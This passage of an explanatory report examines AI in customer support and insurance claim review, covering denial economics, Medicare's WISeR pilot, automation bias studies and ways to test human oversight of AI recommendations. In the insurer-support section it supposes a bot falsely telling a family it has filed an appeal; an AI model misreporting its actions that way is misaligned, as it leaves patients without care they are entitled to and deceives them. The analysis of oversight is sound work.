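In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed its decision and apologized to the staff. It said its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business needs and acknowledged that the jobs were not redundant.

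The bank's own figures gave reason to doubt that the bot alone explained the cuts. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week, so each avoided call would have had to take up 51 minutes of staff time. Even if staff spent only 60% of their hours on calls, each call would have had to last about half an hour. Bots also tend to remove the shortest calls first.

The bank has continued to automate, and iTnews reports that it plans to extend an AI "orchestration agent" beyond its retail bank. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* covers a further round of cuts in 2026 and the bank's denial that the jobs were going overseas. The union called the latest technology redundancies "savage," according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). These are not customer service jobs, so the cuts don't show whether the bank has again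 tried to replace its call center staff.

Advisers at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code. Now they type a request and the software carries out the steps. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a 64% fall in time per case. That figure doesn't show whether customers got what they needed. But this use of AI carries less risk than an unsupervised chatbot, because the adviser decides what should happen and can see whether the code appears.

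L'Oréal and the American software company left employees in charge of the conversation. Alibaba gave its automated agent more freedom, but only for a small set of standardized problems and with a worker responsible for each chat. After the trial, Alibaba extended the system to all its support workers. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had instead used the number of requests their software handled to judge how many people they could do without.

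### Disputing a denial on an insurer's support line

The trials at Alibaba and the software company did not involve insurance, so they can't show how often automated support fails people who want to challenge a denial. But the same steps could fail on an insurer's support line, with worse consequences.

Suppose the daughter of the hip patient from the first section writes to the insurer, "Why have you stopped paying for my mother's nursing facility?" The classifier labels this a coverage question and puts it in the ordinary queue. The bot finds the file and replies, correctly, that the plan no longer considers the care medically necessary. The daughter has no further questions, so the chat ends and the insurer marks the request resolved. She wanted the insurer to change its decision, but nobody has filed an appeal.

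If she has only two days' notice, as Glennette Kell alleges in the nH Predict lawsuit, she could lose through delay alone. In the triage example, a message in the slow queue would wait two days, so an employee would first read it on the day payment stopped.

A bot that recognizes the dispute must then find the appeal procedure for the mother's type of cover. Agents often failed at similar tasks for the imaginary bank, even when they had the right documents. If the daughter says that the hospital has already appealed and the bot doesn't check, it may tell her to wait while the deadline passes. Falsely telling her that it has submitted an appeal could be worse than falsely telling a customer that it has issued a refund, because the customer can see on a bank statement that the refund never came, but the family can't tell an appeal that nobody filed from a slow one.

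Transferring a caller to an employee helps only if that employee can start an appeal or reach someone who can. Support staff can explain a denial, but normally only a clinical reviewer can reconsider a decision about medical necessity. The caller may also not know she has to ask for an appeal.

An insurer could reduce these risks by treating any objection to a denial as a possible appeal. The bot would ask the caller whether she wants to appeal, record the time of her request, and pass urgent cases to a person immediately. It would confirm the appeal only after it has a case number in the appeals system. To find out whether the bot discourages appeals, the insurer could randomly assign callers with recent denials to the bot or an employee, and compare how many in each group appeal before the deadline.

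## How savings shape the choice to automate

An insurer saves money when a caller gives up on an appeal, whether or not anyone designed the support line to discourage her. The amount depends on the price of the care and on how many patients appeal and win.

### What one denial is worth

Let C be the cost of a service, a the share of denials that patients or doctors appeal, and o the share of those appeals that succeed. Let r be the cost of reviewing the request and k the cost of handling an appeal. On average, a denial saves the insurer

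(1 − a·o)·C − r − a·k

because the insurer ends up paying for the service only when someone appeals and wins.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that patients or providers appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, and 95% of those appeals ended in approval. Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of these denials. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023. At that rate, an insurer saves an average of $13,264 per denial, before the costs of review, appeals and any substitute care. The same calculation gives about $20,800 for inpatient rehabilitation and $37,400 for long-term acute care hospitals.

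Although 95% of appeals succeed, so few patients appeal that this barely reduces the insurer's saving. If every patient appealed and the same share won, a denial would save only $800 on average.

The insurer gains less than $13,264 because a private plan may pay the facility less than traditional Medicare does, and most patients who don't go to a nursing facility still need some care. If home nursing cost $4,000, the average saving would fall to about $9,900. If one in ten of the patients who stayed at home also had an extra $15,000 hospital stay, it would fall to about $8,700. The formula also omits the costs of lawsuits and of losing members to other insurers. These costs arrive later and are hard to trace to a particular denial, so a manager watching this quarter's spending may give them little weight.

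The formula also does not distinguish justified denials from unjustified ones. Denying facility care to a patient who would recover equally well at home adds as much to the total as denying it to one who needed it. A large saving is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, but the insurer can profit from a mistaken denial.

### Cheaper review and smaller bills

Each prior authorization submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report *Administrative AI* (2026). That is trivial compared with a $16,000 hospital stay, but the insurer pays for every review, including those that end in approval, so the cost determines which cheaper services it checks.

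If an insurer denies a share d of requests, it gains an average of d·(1 − a·o)·C − r per review, leaving aside the cost of appeals. Here C is the cost of the service, r is the cost of a review, a is the share of denials that are appealed, and o is the share of those appeals that succeed. PHTI reports that insurers initially deny about one request in ten, and its appeal figures for Medicare Advantage imply that about one denial in ten is later reversed. At those rates, a $45 review saves money on average only if the service costs more than $500. If software cuts the cost of a review to $5, the threshold drops to about $56.

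Automation can make it worthwhile for an insurer to check claims that it used to pay automatically because reviewing them cost more than it saved. Cigna applied this logic when it added the nerve test to PxDx. Automation can therefore increase wrongful denials even if the error rate per decision stays the same. Suppose an insurer began checking 100,000 such requests a year and denied 10% of them, the same rate as before. If a fifth of those 10,000 denials were wrong, 2,000 patients would lose coverage they would previously have received.

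An insurer could also use cheaper review to answer existing requests sooner or to read difficult files more carefully. Mello and colleagues conclude that insurers have incentives in both directions.

### Who keeps the money

The organization that decides on a claim does not always keep what a denial saves.

| Arrangement | Who gains when a patient goes without the service | Who gains when review becomes cheaper |
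|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plan | The plan | The plan |
| Insurer running a self-funded employer plan for a flat fee | The employer | The insurer |
| Contractor with a share of savings | The client and the contractor | The contractor |

The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a fixed monthly sum for each member, adjusted for the member's health. The plan can use whatever it does not spend on care for profit, administration or extra benefits that attract new members. Federal rules limit the profit by requiring plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement. A plan that expects to keep a member for years also has reason to pay for treatment that prevents a costlier illness.

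In a self-funded plan, the employer pays for the care, so an insurer that processes claims for a flat fee gains nothing directly from a denial. But it keeps whatever it saves on reviews. If the insurer denied 100 of 1,000 requests for a $1,000 service and ten of those denials were later reversed, the employer would save $90,000. Cutting the cost of each review from $45 to $5 would save the insurer $40,000 on the same requests, even if it denied none of them. The insurer still has an indirect interest in denials, since employers compare medical spending when they choose who will run their plans.

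Other contracts, including some of eviCore's, reward the reviewer for lower spending. This gives the reviewer a direct financial interest in each denial, and the client may find it hard to tell whether spending fell because of less waste or a stricter cut-off.

### The same arithmetic in customer support

In customer support, companies make a similar calculation with smaller sums. They compare the cost of a conversation with an employee to the cost of one with software, and often set a target for the share of requests the software should keep from reaching employees. Some vendors charge for each ticket their software resolves, so their income depends on how the contract defines "resolved."

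Of the 1,000 customers in the previous section, 600 dealt only with the bot. If a conversation with an employee costs $6 and the vendor charges $1 per resolved ticket, the company appears to save $3,000. The 70 customers who come back and reach an employee reduce that to $2,580. Another 130 never return, although the bot didn't solve their problem. If 13 of them take their business elsewhere, and each would have brought in $200 of profit, the company loses $2,600, which is more than it saved.

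If the contract counted silence as a resolution, the company would pay the vendor $600, including $200 for customers the bot failed. Paying only for solutions that customers confirm would give the vendor too little, because most satisfied customers don't reply. The company could instead take back the fee whenever a customer returns within a week. That would reduce the bill to $530, but the company would still pay for the 130 customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

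Deflection targets create a similar problem inside the company. The quickest way to meet one may be to hide the phone number, and the loss of customers will show up in the sales department's figures. An unhappy shopper can go elsewhere the same day, but a health plan member usually has to wait for the next enrollment period, and an employee may have only the plans that the employer offers.

### An arms race with hospitals

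Hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay, so they are buying AI too. "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review," by Mello and colleagues in the January 2026 issue of Health Affairs, reviews the market for AI tools on both sides. Xsolis, which sells such software, counts 21 tools among the article's examples in *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management* and presents the article as support for its own approach. However, the article reports that concrete evidence of how well the tools work remains scarce.

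Mello and colleagues mainly argue that AI may amplify flaws that utilization review already had. Cheaper review could do this, and so could tools that predict which appeals will succeed. Such a tool may learn from an insurer's record that it rarely reverses denials, and a hospital that trusts the prediction will file fewer appeals against that insurer. Fewer appeals lower a in the savings formula, which makes each denial more profitable. Mello and colleagues also describe how errors can compound, because some models learn from the outputs that staff accept, and hurried staff may accept false ones. One large insurer had adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which they considered too many for meaningful oversight.

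They recommend the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly flag a request as not qualifying. Insurers could answer some of the criticism with their own data. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of unfair treatment but "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims."

Hospital software can weaken insurers' incentive to deny claims by making appeals cheaper. If hospitals appealed half of all skilled nursing denials instead of 18%, and won as often as they do now, the insurer's average saving per denial would fall from about $13,300 to $8,400. The success rate would probably drop as hospitals appealed weaker cases, so the saving would fall by less than this.

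The insurer can respond by automating its replies. In January 2026, PHTI held a private workshop for federal officials and executives from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and investment firms. Several participants reported "bot wars," in which automated systems multiply the messages exchanged over a single request. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one healthcare provider said. By PHTI's figures, one round of submission and review costs the two sides about $70 in total. If AI halved that but the average request took two and a half rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $87.50. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim, including the price of the software.

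The contest extends to billing. Many doctors now use AI "scribes," which write notes by listening to visits. Fuller notes can justify billing a visit as more complex. After one hospital system adopted a scribe, it billed 5% more established patients' visits at the highest level and 7% more at the second-highest level. Monthly revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per clinician. Some of this increase may correct years of underbilling, since doctors don't always record everything they do. But patients can still owe a larger share of the bill for the same visit.

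Some insurers have responded by "downcoding," or paying for a simpler visit than the doctor billed. If they apply these cuts to every practice, small and rural practices that never bought a scribe lose income without having gained from the higher billing. The workshop's evidence on all of this is limited, because much of it is anonymous accounts from participants, and claims data take time to appear.

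Higher spending can also mean patients are getting care they were owed. Healthcare Economist's *How are payers and providers using AI?* points out that if hospitals submit better requests, insurers will reject fewer of them, which helps patients but raises costs.

Insurers and providers could both save money by settling more requests during the patient's visit. In PHTI's example, a doctor requests 18 physical therapy sessions, and the software shows that 12 could be approved immediately and lists what the insurer needs to consider the rest. Optum Rx and Cleveland Clinic reported 88% fewer appeals in a pilot of a similar system for drugs. Extending such systems is difficult because insurers' rules differ widely. Four large insurers require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3% of those codes are on all four lists.

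### WISeR and payment by denial

This incentive is unusually easy to see in WISeR, the pilot in traditional Medicare, because the government publishes the payment terms. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers more than a dozen kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies, one per state, review the requests and claims, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

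CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a company earns when it denies a request for prior authorization. The payment is roughly

0.25 × B × (1 − D) × Q

where B is Medicare's average regional spending when a patient receives the service, D is the share of claims for it that Medicare already denied on medical grounds in 2025, and Q is an adjustment for quality. With B at $1,000, D at 10% and no quality penalty, a denial earns $225.

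The contractor earns $225 for each denial and nothing for an approval, but it bears the cost of every review. If a review costs $45, the contractor has to deny one request in five to break even. At $5, it has to deny only about one in 45. Automation reduces the number of denials the contractor needs to stay in business, but each further denial still brings in $225. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors don't face this pressure, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that earlier Medicare audits paid by contingency fee caused denials and a large backlog of appeals.

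CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The company earns at most one payment per patient for a given service, however many resubmissions it processes, and loses that payment if a later submission or an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions and can withhold money or end a company's participation.

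Under the guide, doctors are also exempt from review for at least a year if they submit ten or more requests and at least 90% are approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and the Washington contractor chose 80%, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026).

The risk of losing its payment deters the company from wrongful denials only if someone contests them. DLA Piper points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and billed for it, so a doctor who wants to appeal must first risk not being paid. If the patient abandons the treatment, the company keeps its payment even if the denial was wrong.

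The quality adjustment is also small. Low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to program records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. In the example above, a company with 1,000 paid denials and the worst score would lose $22,500, which it could recover with 111 more denials. The threat of losing the contract may influence companies more than the reduced payments do.

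### WISeR's first year

The companies struggled at the start. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six between January and March. New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the deadline was three. Genzeon took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about "denial patterns that raise questions."

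According to EFF's records, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures are hard to interpret because CMS picked services with a history of suspected waste, and some requests may have lacked documents. The launch also produced mistaken approvals. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, had told CMS beforehand that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

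The best evidence on the program's effect is a JAMA research letter, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from the national trend, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

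Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, also reports that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so a general fall in medical care is an unlikely explanation. The records were not limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on the people WISeR covers may have been larger. If those people normally received half of the injections, and nobody else's care changed, their use of injections would have fallen by 30%.

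The study can't distinguish requests that were denied from those that were delayed or that doctors decided not to make. Early backlogs could explain part of the larger initial drop. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and wonders whether the extra work will be worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care.

Congress may still end the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal resolution, but current government funding expires on December 11, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

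### The case for reviewing care

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more care. In 2023, less than 1% of spending on the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services and outpatient care required prior authorization, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. Some of the care they provide exposes patients to risk for little benefit, and taxpayers and other members pay for it. An insurer that approved everything would also attract fraud. On this view, review protects patients and holds down premiums, and it should be improved where it is slow or done badly.

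WISeR's choice of services fits that argument. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) considers the choice defensible because the services have public coverage criteria, are typically elective, and are not the first treatment a doctor would try. The services include arthroscopic knee surgery for osteoarthritis. The pilot excludes emergency care.

The savings can also be large compared with the cost of the paperwork. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, or up to $400 a year for a member whose care costs $8,000. At the rates PHTI gives, two reviews would cost the insurer and the doctor about $140 in total, leaving up to $260 for lower premiums or other care.

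The case for automation is stronger if it speeds up approvals. Stanford Health Policy reports that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, so software that recognized the clear cases could spare most patients the wait. Rediger (2026), in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, argues that AI could also catch missing documents before a hospital submits a claim, saving an average of $25 in work per denied claim. But the high approval rate also supports reviewing fewer requests, since most reviews only delay care that the insurer will pay for anyway.

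Medicare can also control spending by cutting prices. On the day WISeR began, CMS separately set a flat price for skin substitutes, which it had also put on WISeR's list. Think Global Health reports that the change should save Medicare nearly $20 billion a year. A price cut saves money without anyone reviewing individual patients' cases, but it can't stop a doctor from using a product on someone who doesn't need it.

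The defense is weak mainly because estimates of savings count all the care patients did not receive, useful or not. Neprash says the key question about WISeR is still "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Bair proposes measuring pain, mobility and quality of life, which billing records capture poorly. The pilot will have removed waste if patients in the six states receive 15% fewer injections and do as well as similar patients elsewhere, but if they are in more pain or need more surgery later, some of the savings will have come from withholding care they needed.

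## What human review of an automated recommendation achieves

In WISeR a licensed clinician must review every denial, and private insurers give the same assurance about their own systems. Blumenthal (2025) notes in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* that the insurers in the Senate investigation said predictive technology did not have final authority over their denials. Their statement can be true even if the review is worthless, because a doctor who signs a denial without reading the file has still made the decision.

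### The time a review takes

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 PxDx denials, or 100 hours in total over two months. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 74 doctors in those two months. At that rate, the doctor who denied 121,000 claims would have needed almost five years. Alan Muney, who led the design of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

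Five minutes is only an illustration, since a duplicate bill may need less time and a long hospital record far more. But review time limits how much a doctor can read. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor can read about three pages in five minutes and about five words in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputes that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

Reviews before treatment take longer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Cigna spreadsheets from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization request and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were its doctors' average times, but Debby Day, a former medical director, said they were the maximum. According to ProPublica, court testimony in a case involving Aetna put one medical director's workload at up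 to 10,000 cases a year. Handling 10,000 would leave at most 12 minutes for each.

Insurers could resolve much of the uncertainty about what human review achieves by publishing how long their doctors spend on the files they deny. Insurers have not shared that information, according to Stanford researchers quoted in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* (Becker's Payer Issues).

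### What a reviewer needs

Time helps only if the reviewer has the full file. Mello and colleagues warn that when software selects the evidence and writes a summary, it may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. Reviewers using UnitedHealthcare's evidence-finding tool still had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable," according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That check would catch a misread note but could miss an important one the software never displayed.

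The reviewer also needs relevant expertise. ProPublica points out that an anesthesiologist working for an insurer can overrule a patient's oncologist. A generalist can confirm that a file lacks a required test result, but may not recognize when an unusual cancer justifies an exception to the guideline.

Day's experience suggests that it can be hard to disagree with a recommendation when the employer measures speed. She reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about, and found serious errors in their work. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended denying a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip.

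Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly score. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced 87% of the scores by adding up the time allotted for each doctor's cases and dividing by the hours the doctor worked. By that formula, a doctor who handles only prior authorizations and spends six minutes on each, instead of the four allotted, scores 67%. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk losing her job. She says her managers discussed her speed but never whether her decisions were right, and that nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned them.

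Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said that it forbids rubber-stamping and does not tie doctors' pay to denials or handle times. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since denials take more work. Another former medical director said denials were easier, because the nurses supplied wording that a doctor could paste in. Both could be right about different cases. Whoever prepares the file makes one answer easier to give, and a program that drafts denials would make denying easier, as Day's nurses did. NaviHealth reportedly set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, which would also penalize disagreement with the prediction.

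Finally, the reviewer should record a reason specific to the patient, such as "walks 50 meters unaided and no longer needs daily nursing," rather than pasted wording that could fit hundreds of patients. An auditor can check a specific reason against the chart. But a language model can now produce a specific-sounding reason for any patient, so the auditor also needs a log of the documents the reviewer opened.

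### Experiments on automation bias

Even a well-informed reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, a tendency known as automation bias. Researchers usually test for it by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about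 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes wrong advice persuasive. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

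In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the software was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the software's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. The result is still relevant to insurance, where a recommendation to deny can come with a quotation from the guideline and an extract from the chart.

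The estimated size of the problem depends heavily on which decisions researchers count. Physicians in this study gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the software in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But they could have made that mistake in only 48 of those decisions, so they made it 35% of the time it was possible. An insurer could accurately report the 2.3% figure even if its reviewers made this mistake in a third of the cases where their judgment was most needed.

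*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that the experts reversed a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%). They corrected an error after good advice in only 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but the experts' estimates appeared to be further off when they were rushed.

Other studies found smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments, which found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its output and those who did not. The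 doctors are therefore unlikely to have copied the output wholesale, though a comparison of notes could miss occasional bad decisions.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a wrong recommendation, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback cut radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

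Asking reviewers whether they trust the software would not reveal much. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants in a mostly nursing sample trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40% with incorrect advice, but their confidence did not vary with whether the advice was right.

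### From clinicians to insurance reviewers

None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers. The Stanford researchers quoted by Becker's Payer Issues found no study that compared reviews with and without AI on denials or on denials later reversed on appeal. The closest evidence is that denials rose during UnitedHealthcare's early test of its sorting model, but the rise may have come from better reviews rather than from reviewers deferring to the software.

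Automation bias may well be greater at an insurer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to commit to their own answer before seeing the software's, while an insurance reviewer may see the recommendation first. The reviewer also never meets the patient and may have a quota. If the software is right 98% of the time, months of correct recommendations may teach reviewers to stop checking. The ten correct mammogram suggestions were meant to have the same effect in one sitting.

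Insurance reviewers, however, apply written criteria, which may be easier to check than a diagnosis from an image. They also handle the same kinds of request every day and could learn where a tool tends to fail. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that a clinician's signature guarantees independent judgment, but they can't establish an error rate for insurers.

### Whether requiring a human can make matters worse

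*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people do this poorly. The oversight requirement then gives officials a false sense of security, so they adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who failed to intervene.

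The argument fits insurance well in one respect. When a company responds to criticism of its software by saying that a doctor makes every decision, it does not show that the software is accurate or that the doctor corrects its errors.

Green also discusses evidence against the pessimistic view from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault led a child-welfare screening tool to show some incorrect risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also somewhat selective in using advice, correcting almost five errors for each right answer they abandoned. Human reviewers can therefore improve decisions, at least when they have information of their own and time to use it.

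A more practical reply is that a denial with no human reviewer would probably be worse. A doctor who could lose their license may refuse to sign an absurd denial, and a court can question that doctor afterwards. But Green would not simply remove the human. He wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, show that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting it. Insurers face no equivalent public review, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence. The remaining disagreement is about whether a signature should count as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether it works.

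### How responsibility spreads

If the hip patient loses her nursing facility coverage by mistake, several parties can give accurate accounts that leave nobody at fault. The tool's maker supplied an estimate but did not make the decision. The contractor followed the insurer's policy. The doctor relied on a file other staff had prepared, and the insurer hired a licensed doctor to decide.

How easily they can do this depends on whether the insurer and its contractor have the same owner. naviHealth belongs to the same group as UnitedHealthcare. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* says it has since become Optum Home & Community Care. A UnitedHealthcare member therefore deals with one corporate parent, while a Humana member's decision may involve two unrelated companies. A Humana policy from August 2020 said that contractors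 might use AI systems in their work for the company. To the Senate subcommittee, Humana's policies appeared to give contractors more freedom than Humana's own staff to leave humans out of decisions.

Splitting a review between two people can weaken it. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each catch 80% of mistaken recommendations. If they check independently, only 4 of every 100 mistakes get past both of them. If the doctor instead signs whatever arrives, assuming the nurse has checked it, 20 get through, although the file shows two reviews. The nurse may also check less carefully because a doctor will look later, which can let more mistakes through.

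An insurer can limit this by making one named person responsible for the decision and giving that person access to the original records. It would also need to keep the software's output and the nurse's notes so that anyone investigating a mistake could find where it began.

### Measuring whether review works

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect. A low rate alone does not show whether the review is effective.

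| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong denials issued | 0 | 180 |

An insurer with accurate software and careful reviewers can have the same low override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject) as an insurer with poor software and reviewers who miss almost every error. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from bad software or from reviewers who wrongly reject correct recommendations. The override rate equals ec + (1 − e)w, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake.

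An insurer can estimate c by planting errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognize mistakes in AI advice, using healthcare as its example. An insurer could add invented files with wrong recommendations to the normal queue and ensure that the resulting decisions are never sent out. If Insurer B's reviewers caught 10% of the planted errors and rarely rejected good advice, its 2% override rate would imply that about 20% of the software's recommendations were wrong. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate will be wrong.

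Another method is to hide the recommendation from some reviewers. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 70.2% of the diagnoses by doctors who saw an AI system's list matched it, compared with 55.1% for doctors who did not see the list. The 15-point gap measures the list's influence. An insurer could similarly show reviewers the recommendation for a random selection of files, hide it for the rest, and compare denial rates. To reliably detect a rise in the denial rate from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 files in each group, a small number for a company that handles millions of requests.

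A difference between the groups would show that the recommendation influenced reviewers, but not which group was right. To find that out, independent doctors have to reread a random sample of denials with the full records. The sample must be random because the few patients who appeal may differ from the rest. The doctors should not know what the software recommended or what the insurer decided, so some approvals have to be mixed in. If they judged 10% of 400 denials to be wrong, the true share would probably be between 7% and 13%. At half an hour per file, reviewing the 400 denials would take 200 hours.

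The Senate subcommittee recommended audits of insurers whose denial rates rise sharply. These audits would miss an insurer whose reviewers had always signed everything, because its denial rate would not rise.

### Support agents who approve drafts or watch several chats

Human review in customer support takes two similar forms. In one, an employee reads each AI draft and decides whether to send it. In the other, software answers customers directly while an employee watches several chats and can step in. No published experiment seems to have planted errors in drafts to see whether support agents catch them. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that people who review online platforms' automated decisions often have a tight schedule and many cases.

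The same time calculation applies to customer-support chats. Suppose an employee supervises ten chats, and the software sends a 60-word reply in each every minute. Reading one reply takes about 15 seconds, so the employee can read only four of the ten, even without opening any order records. Alerts can direct attention to chats that are going badly, as they did on Taobao, but a customer who believes a wrong answer may give no sign of trouble. To find those cases, the company would have to check a random sample of the chats that never set off an alert.

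An employee who approves drafts can stop a wrong answer before the customer sees it. But the share of drafts employees edit is as ambiguous as an insurer's override rate. To test the review, the company could occasionally insert a draft with the wrong refund deadline and block it from reaching the customer. It could also withhold drafts on a random tenth of tickets and compare those answers with the ones that started from drafts. Employees also need access to the customer's account and permission to depart from the draft, without losing a bonus because they took longer.

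Most customer-support errors do less harm than a wrongly denied hospital stay, so having a person check every message may not be worthwhile. A company could send simple delivery updates without review and use the time saved to check replies that refuse a refund or close an account.

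## Appeals, and what overturned denials say about error

When an insurer's reviewers miss a mistake, the patient's main remedy is to appeal. Most of the public evidence about how often insurers are wrong also comes from appeals, although most patients never file one.

### Where a patient can appeal

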